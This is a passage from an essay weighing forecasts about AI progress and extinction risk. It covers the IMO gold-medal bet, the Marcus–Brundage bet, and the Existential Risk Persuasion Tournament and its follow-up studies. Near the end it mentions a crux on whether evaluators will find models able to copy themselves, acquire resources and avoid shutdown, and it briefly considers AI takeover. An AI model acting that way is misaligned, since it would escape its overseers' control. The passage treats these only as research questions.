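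Other people's forecasts support the commenter. Another reader gave gold a 30% chance and, when asked why, cited only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same scoring, that reader earned 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky. A trader on a public prediction market about the bet reported pushing the market's probability down from 58% to 40% in its early days. A forecast of 40% scores 1.3 bits more than Yudkowsky's, which is a larger margin than his over Christiano. A researcher in the comments thought most people working in deep learning would also have gone above 16%. None of these forecasts depended on a theory of hard takeoff, so Yudkowsky's 16% is weak evidence for his theory.

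### What Christiano expected to learn

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

These figures imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, so he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if AI was going to take off abruptly as if it was not. If gold had an 8% chance and would have raised his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, four years without gold should have lowered it only to about 28%, because the two possible results, weighted by their chances, must average to 30%.

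He then listed what the bet would hardly test:

- deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems;
- whether trends are a good guide to the future, since there was almost no trend in this area to extend;
- whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving;
- whether investors pour money into important uses of AI before a takeoff, since theorem proving had little economic value.

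The last two items are the main reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff, so the bet did not test most of the original disagreement. It is therefore odd that Christiano was prepared to move as far as 50%. He reasoned that an early success would suggest that AI advances more through bursts of engineering effort than through the steady growth of machine learning. But someone who believes in gradual progress elsewhere should still expect an occasional burst in a neglected field.

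### Gold without the hardest problem

In July 2024 a Google system reached the silver standard, which Christiano had said would not surprise him. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he posted detailed rules on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the time limits and submit a single proof for each problem. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He blamed his low estimate partly on a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

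That month, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. The post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement, in which one of its researchers recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier set of problems by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought gold by 2025 less likely than Christiano did.

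Both models failed on problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's definition, so he was right to doubt that an AI would solve it. Yudkowsky had not bet on that question, so nobody earned credit for it. Christiano had also said that gold without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction as solving it would, but by less. By his own rule, he should have ended up below 50% on a hard takeoff.

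Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was uninformative because of the problems that happened to come up. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, extremely hard one. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and the specialized system that reached silver in 2024 had solved one rated 40. The new models were therefore more reliable, writing five complete proofs without a logical gap and with only one submission each, but they showed no new kind of ability.

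This is persuasive about July 2025, but the bet compared 2025 with what people had expected in 2021. If AI could already solve such problems by May, Christiano had underestimated its progress, and attentive observers had found out only a little before the contest. Even then, they were not certain. When one commenter on OpenAI's announcement called the medal "not an update for anyone paying attention", another replied that the market had stood at around 40% just before it.

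Epoch AI's argument reveals a weakness in the bet. With a more typical set of problems, the same two models might have fallen just short of gold, and Christiano would then have earned an eighth of a bit even though the AI was no worse. The medal also gave little information about how an AI had won it. A former olympiad medalist had pointed out in 2022 that a program built to solve geometry problems and equations by lengthy calculation might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems without any general ability. Christiano, too, had thought a specialized theorem prover was the most likely winner. General-purpose language models won instead. That ought to matter more for the future of AI than whether the medal was gold, but neither man had made a forecast about it.

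### From school problems to research

AI has since moved on to problems that professional mathematicians could not solve. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt staked $750 against $250 from Besiroglu, who is one of the three writers who call Yudkowsky's theory of extinction unfalsifiable.

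Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. OpenAI had just announced that its model Astra had solved ten open questions, and although no AI had yet written the kind of paper the bet required, he expected one very soon. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that the models still lacked many of the skills mathematicians use but could make up for this with superhuman abilities elsewhere. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

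A month later, OpenAI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Crossed Wires* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) discusses a dispute over the company's use of data and what such breakthroughs mean for scientific prizes. *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* (Wright, 2026) reports that a mathematician caught up in the controversy said "the game is up".

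These results make it hard to dismiss the gold medal as the luck of an easy year. They also strengthen the first of Christiano's two updates, about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but are much less informative about the second. AI went from school problems to a famous research problem in 14 months, which is very fast, but it did so in visible steps: 28 points, then 35, then ten open questions, then Navier–Stokes. Someone who expected smooth but rapid progress would have predicted something similar. The bet used speed as a stand-in for abruptness, and neither man had said how short the interval between steps would have to be to count as a jump. Companies now invest heavily in mathematical AI, so Christiano's view of crowded fields applies to it, and the two sides could agree on such an interval for the next steps.

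The results are almost no evidence about extinction, because nobody can infer an AI's goals from a correct proof. Besiroglu, who rejects Yudkowsky's theory, correctly forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Such progress is therefore about as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's, a likelihood ratio near 1. Mathematics is also a field where others can check the work. A commenter on the 2025 medal argued that proofs were no evidence of how AI would act in real-world conditions, where mistakes and bad intentions are harder to detect.

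### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic of current AI methods, tried to avoid relying on a single skill. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

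- follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies, and learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

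A panel of judges will decide the bet, and ten separate systems built for one task each will not count. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident of winning. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, that would require about an 89% chance of success on each, including the Oscar-caliber screenplay.

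In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage an average 17% chance of winning, while his odds implied 91%. The outcome will provide 2.4 bits of evidence for the 91% estimate over the 17% estimate if Brundage wins, and 3.2 bits in the other direction if he loses. That makes this bet a much sharper test than the olympiad bet, although Marcus asked readers not to infer his own probability from the odds.

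The bet is still open, with a little over a year to run. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged him correct and thought that AI could perhaps pass only the reading task. That count is now out of date, especially for science and mathematics. Solving a problem like Navier–Stokes might persuade the judges that AI has passed the Nobel-caliber task, depending on whether they count mathematics as science and how much people helped. But Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so if the judges reject its books and screenplays, it will have to pass everything else.

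Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. That is one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and a win for Brundage would support it. A win for Marcus would show only that such AI had not arrived by 2027, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when it will. Neither outcome would test whether a general AI would be dangerous, and the two men are not on opposite sides of that question. Marcus worries about rapid progress without matching progress on aligning AI with human values, and Brundage thinks there should be brakes on development.

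Another of Brundage's forecasts was closer to the subject of catastrophe. In 2025 he wrote that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor judged this "likely false" because there was no strong sign of it. But Brundage had predicted that AI would be able to cause such an incident, not that one would happen, so a year without a disaster doesn't show he was wrong.

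## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A bet like Christiano's compares two people on one question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helps to run, put many questions to 169 people, about half superforecasters and half domain experts. Some questions would resolve within three years, and others concerned human extinction by 2100. The institute could later check whether the most accurate near-term forecasters had been more or less worried about extinction than the others.

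The organizers knew that their method was poorly suited to existential risk. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Four stages and two kinds of reward

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the process to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every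 stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

All participants estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included the population falling below 5,000. Each participant also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of training AI models.

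Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organizers also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that uses the tournament's forecasts. Nobody can collect a prize for being right about extinction in 2100, so for distant dates the organizers rewarded what they called intersubjective accuracy.

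### What the two groups forecast

The experts in the rows on AI and nuclear war are specialists in those fields. All figures are medians for the period up to 2100.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe from any source | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any source | 6% | 1% |

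Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%. Geology and astronomy supply a long record of these risks, and the experts were no more alarmed about them than the other group was.

The experts and superforecasters also disagreed more about what advanced AI would do than about when it would arrive. The experts expected it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

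The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One said he waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

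The participants may not have been typical experts or superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with existential risk. But Karger said that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the dangers were not real, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disaster. It is hard to tell whether these factors raised or lowered the medians.

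The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by wording, but acknowledged that researchers had barely studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

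### Predicting what others will predict

Intersubjective accuracy measures how closely a person predicts other people's forecasts. A participant gives her own estimate for 2100, then guesses what the superforecasters and the experts will say, and earns more the closer her guesses are. If careful thinkers tend to approach the truth, her best way to guess their answers is to think carefully herself. On questions about the effects of COVID-19 policies, the method had produced forecasts about as good as those made under ordinary scoring.

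Participants with high intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were good at predicting other participants' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) also reports that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how worried others were. This group's forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being embarrassingly proved wrong.

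That may be right, but anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only beyond some level of ability, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. There is also a statistical reason for caution. Suppose the median estimate is 1%, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between its true value and their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% misses the median by 0.45 percentage points, while someone at 20% misses by 9.5. Both have made the same mistake of assuming that others resemble them, but a score based on percentage points makes the worried person look far less perceptive.

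Predicting opinion is also a different skill from predicting events, as the Metaculus forecast in the dispute between Rees and Pinker showed.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the level of a participant in the 3rd percentile.

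The worst forecasts were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual AI results on three standard tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and at the mathematics olympiad.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
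| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 metric tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

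Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. This is a reason to be wary of records built on such questions. A rule that always predicts no change gives a new catastrophe zero probability, yet it would keep an excellent record until one occurred.

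Finally, the institute sorted participants into quarters by their scores on the resolved questions and compared the median estimate of long-term risk in each. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### How much the missing correlation means

A study can fail to find a correlation because none exists or because its measurements are too crude. Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and several of them had related outcomes. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on the mathematics, general knowledge and reading questions, so those questions come closer to measuring one judgment than three.

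The participants also differed little in skill, so luck probably explains much of the difference in their scores. Suppose the real correlation between lasting forecasting skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, but only a tenth of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 times the square root of a tenth, or 0.09. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute would probably have missed the relationship.

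But a longer list of similar questions might not have helped. In the 2024 interview, before the scoring, Karger said he had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found hardly any short-range questions on which their median forecasts differed much. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Most of the questions could therefore provide only weak evidence, with likelihood ratios near 1, and Karger correctly predicted that the results would be muddled. In 2023 the institute had already brought skeptics and worried experts together to look for questions on which their forecasts would differ more.

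The null result still counts against the common argument that the superforecasters' 1% deserves more trust than the experts' 6% because superforecasters have the best record. In this tournament their record was no better than the experts', and more accurate individuals did not tend to give lower estimates. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that some of the top forecasters in another contest, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shared their view.

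### Whether the AI misses should count for more

An average over 38 questions gives a question about the price of hydrogen as much weight as one about the progress of AI, so it is a poor way to judge whom to believe about AI.

Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, or 6 bits. That is nearly enough to move a reader from 9 to 1 against the experts to 9 to 1 in their favor. Multiplying assumes that the four outcomes were independent, but all of them depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single outcome, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, a little over one bit. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between. The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. For the olympiad gold, Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts make the two groups look about equally bad, while the logarithmic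 score separates them by 1.9 bits.

The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field. People with that tendency will seem to have good judgment about any technology that happens to advance quickly, but it made climate experts less accurate than the superforecasters.

Even if the experts did understand AI better, being right about what it would be able to do doesn't show that they are right about whether it will kill people. A survey after the tournament asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of people in nearly every field, arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered had put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225%, and put the chance of extinction at 1% if AGI arrived. The median expert's figures were 2% and 6%. Assuming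 AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate but left it at a sixth of the experts'. Superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress have good reason to raise their estimates of the risk, but they don't have to raise them to the experts' level, because most of the gap comes from a disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, which no question has tested yet.

### How long forecasting skill lasts

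Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that resolved within months, but the tournament asked them about the rest of the century. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on whether forecasting skill extends to such long-range questions and found little he could use. Past forecasters were often vague. In 1964, for example, some predicted "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That forecast was either right or decades off, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and most never arranged for anyone to check their forecasts.

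Reviews of technology forecasts have the same problems. A 2013 review by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but there is no obvious way to guess at random when a technology will appear, and Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing. He also thought that people exaggerate how quickly experts' accuracy fell with time in Tetlock's earlier research. Accuracy moved toward chance over five years, but by less than he had assumed.

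The best direct evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, such as borders and the number of nuclear powers, to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. The specialists' advantage on nuclear proliferation fits a broader pattern. Accuracy declined more slowly over 25 years on subjects where expertise helped in the short range than on subjects where it did not. This supports using short-range scores as a guide to longer-range ones when the subject stays the same. The researchers are cautious about this because they had few forecasters, a crude measure of expertise and a flawed probability scale.

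They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The experts would have looked even better if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but their advantage would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. A 25-year record of success thus depended on a single rare event not happening, and forecasts of extinction are about events of that kind.

The forecasting record on AI is short and mixed. A review published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an early AI tournament on Metaculus barely beat chance, though they did about as well on questions two years ahead as on those less than a year ahead. More recent forecasts have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was that AI would solve 40% of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems by the end of the year, and it solved 40.7%. On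 a test of hacking skills, the forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasters were predicting results one year ahead on benchmarks that AI companies were already working on, while participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and had to look up to three years ahead.

### The case against using the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think governments should not base policy on its estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a skeptic.

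Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Extinction by AI has no comparable reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether humans will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen such an impact, because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. No theory of that kind connects today's AI to extinction, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

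Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of very small risks, because it cannot reveal whether she exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. If each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

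These numbers are much larger than they need to be. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions under the logarithmic score, or 1,100 if all of them concern events with less than a 1% chance. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. The main obstacle is finding 300 independent events that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the result to carry over. So their argument rests mainly on the lack of a reference class, and the arithmetic adds less than it seems to.

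Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages forecasters to avoid very low figures, because it gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof.

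If they had to choose, they would put more weight on the superforecasters than on the AI experts, because earlier research had found that domain experts do worse. The 2025 scores have weakened that reason, since the two groups scored about the same overall and, on AI questions, the experts gave higher probabilities to the outcomes that occurred.

Karger defends publishing such estimates on the grounds that policymakers rely on forecasts anyway. A legislator who holds or refuses a hearing on extinction has already assumed something about whether the risk is large enough to discuss. Written numbers let others see such assumptions and argue with them. Central banks have tracked inflation expectations for decades for similar reasons. Karger thinks the two groups' medians could be both too high or both too low. He advises testing a decision with each group's estimate. If the decision is the same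 at 0.38% and at 3%, the groups' dispute doesn't matter for it, but if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident. Clancy's results on whether faster science is worth its dangers did depend on the choice of estimate.

Suppose a program would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 24 million lives on average if the experts' 3% is right, and 3 million if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. A program costing a few billion dollars would be a bargain on either estimate. But if the true risk were one in a million, it would save only 800 lives on average, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Karger's test therefore settles some decisions between the experts and the superforecasters, but it can't resolve the objection that both medians might be thousands of times too high.

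Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect restrictions to increase the danger, and adopt measures that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also ask whether their measures would be good enough if the risk were high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a figure of 3% cannot justify a drastic policy by itself, but an unreliable estimate of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

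They do accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's scores on particular tests or its effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a relevant record on such events.

### The institute's later panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects many forecasts of that sort. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Early on, readers found an error in how the institute had presented a question about what the panelists themselves would later say, and the institute revised its report.

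The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports survey answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The dates are not strictly comparable because the definitions and participants have changed, but the superforecasters no longer seem more cautious than the experts.

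In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the same panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them by about half.

Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. The survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, the organization that runs the test, reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

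Superforecasters have become at least as impressed by AI as the experts, without becoming more pessimistic about it. Seventy percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. Those answers don't measure extinction risk, since a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 5% chance of disaster. But they fit the tournament's finding that people's beliefs about AI's abilities poorly predict their beliefs about its dangers.

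In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. An AI model with a superforecaster's record would face the same difficulty as a human superforecaster in estimating the probability of extinction, but it could answer far more questions and so build a record on rare events much faster.

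The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would be much stronger evidence for the experts (9 to 1) than a no would be for the superforecasters (1.09 to 1). Other questions concern labor force participation, the share of software in the American economy, and deaths from nuclear weapons. The institute plans to use the answers to check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over eight, and whether those who are accurate over eight years are more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

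## The search for questions that would change minds by 2030

The organizers of the 2022 tournament wrote its questions, and worried participants answered most of the short-range ones much as skeptics did. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the two sides to look for better questions together in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence would change each of their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work by 11 skeptics and 11 experts concerned about AI. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger issue, in this case whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nearly all the cruxes had to resolve by 2030.

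### Who took part and how far they moved

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funds work on AI risk, paid for the study. Its staff recommended people for the concerned group and suggested background reading for the skeptics.

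Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' extra work included the reading and three question sessions with experts on AI risk, so they had ample exposure to the arguments for concern.

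Neither group's median forecast changed much. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group had 11 people, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. In the concerned group, the same person held that position before and after, and had lowered their forecast by five points because people were taking the danger more seriously than expected. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were beginning to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited this reaction, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had found that the record of extinctions following the arrival of humans was less bleak than expected, and one had come to think that AI might take over without killing everyone. The last gave no reason. Most of the change therefore came from the news,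 not from the skeptics' arguments.

In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. Some participants still complained that their opponents had missed the point, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer. But small changes of belief are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed scholars described some change of belief after a collaboration, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The participants in the AI study also had little new evidence, since they had mostly read and talked.

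### What a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question's worth to one person by its value of information, or how far that person expects the answer to move them. More exactly, it is the average improvement the person expects in their logarithmic score on the larger question. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the event that the crux asks about. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

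where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the distance from the old forecast p to the new forecast q. A question scores well if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot.

The study gives two examples, each about as informative as the best question for a typical member of one group. The table shows the calculation for each, using base-2 logarithms.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
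|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average of the two | 25% | 1% |
| Value of information | 0.042 | 0.0077 |
| Value of knowing whether the catastrophe will happen | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Question's share of that value | 5% | 9.5% |

These shares somewhat overstate the questions' value. The study asked for forecasts on 37 questions, though not everyone answered all of them, and most called for only about ten minutes' thought. Each participant's largest value from so many rough guesses will tend to be exaggerated. When the study ranked questions by their value to the median member of a group, the best one that resolves by 2030 was worth 2.4% to the concerned and 1.2% to the skeptics.

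As in the argument about MIRI's growing confidence, the weighted average of the possible later forecasts has to equal the present forecast. The concerned participant in the table has an 80% chance of raising her forecast by 4.7 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 18.8, so the expected change is zero. If she expected to end up at 30% on average, she would already have reason to forecast 30% and should do so now.

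One skeptic noticed this during the study. When asked how likely their forecast was to change over the next seven years, they said about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. That implied the forecast was already too low, so they raised it tenfold. The same rule limits how much any skeptic can expect to learn. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already contributes the full 0.1%.

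A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people can expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. Their disagreement is what each would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. The value is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer, weighted by a blend of the two people's probabilities for the crux. If the value is negative, the answer would, on average, drive them further apart.

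### The best shared question

The question that did most to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organization that tests AI models. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, no other question resolving by 2030 was expected to reduce their disagreement more.

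Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

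The study's blend of their two probabilities is 22%, which makes the average gap about 21.7 points, one point less than the current 22.7. The published reduction is 1.2 points because disagreement measured by logarithmic scores falls by 5.35%, and 5.35% of 22.7 is 1.2.

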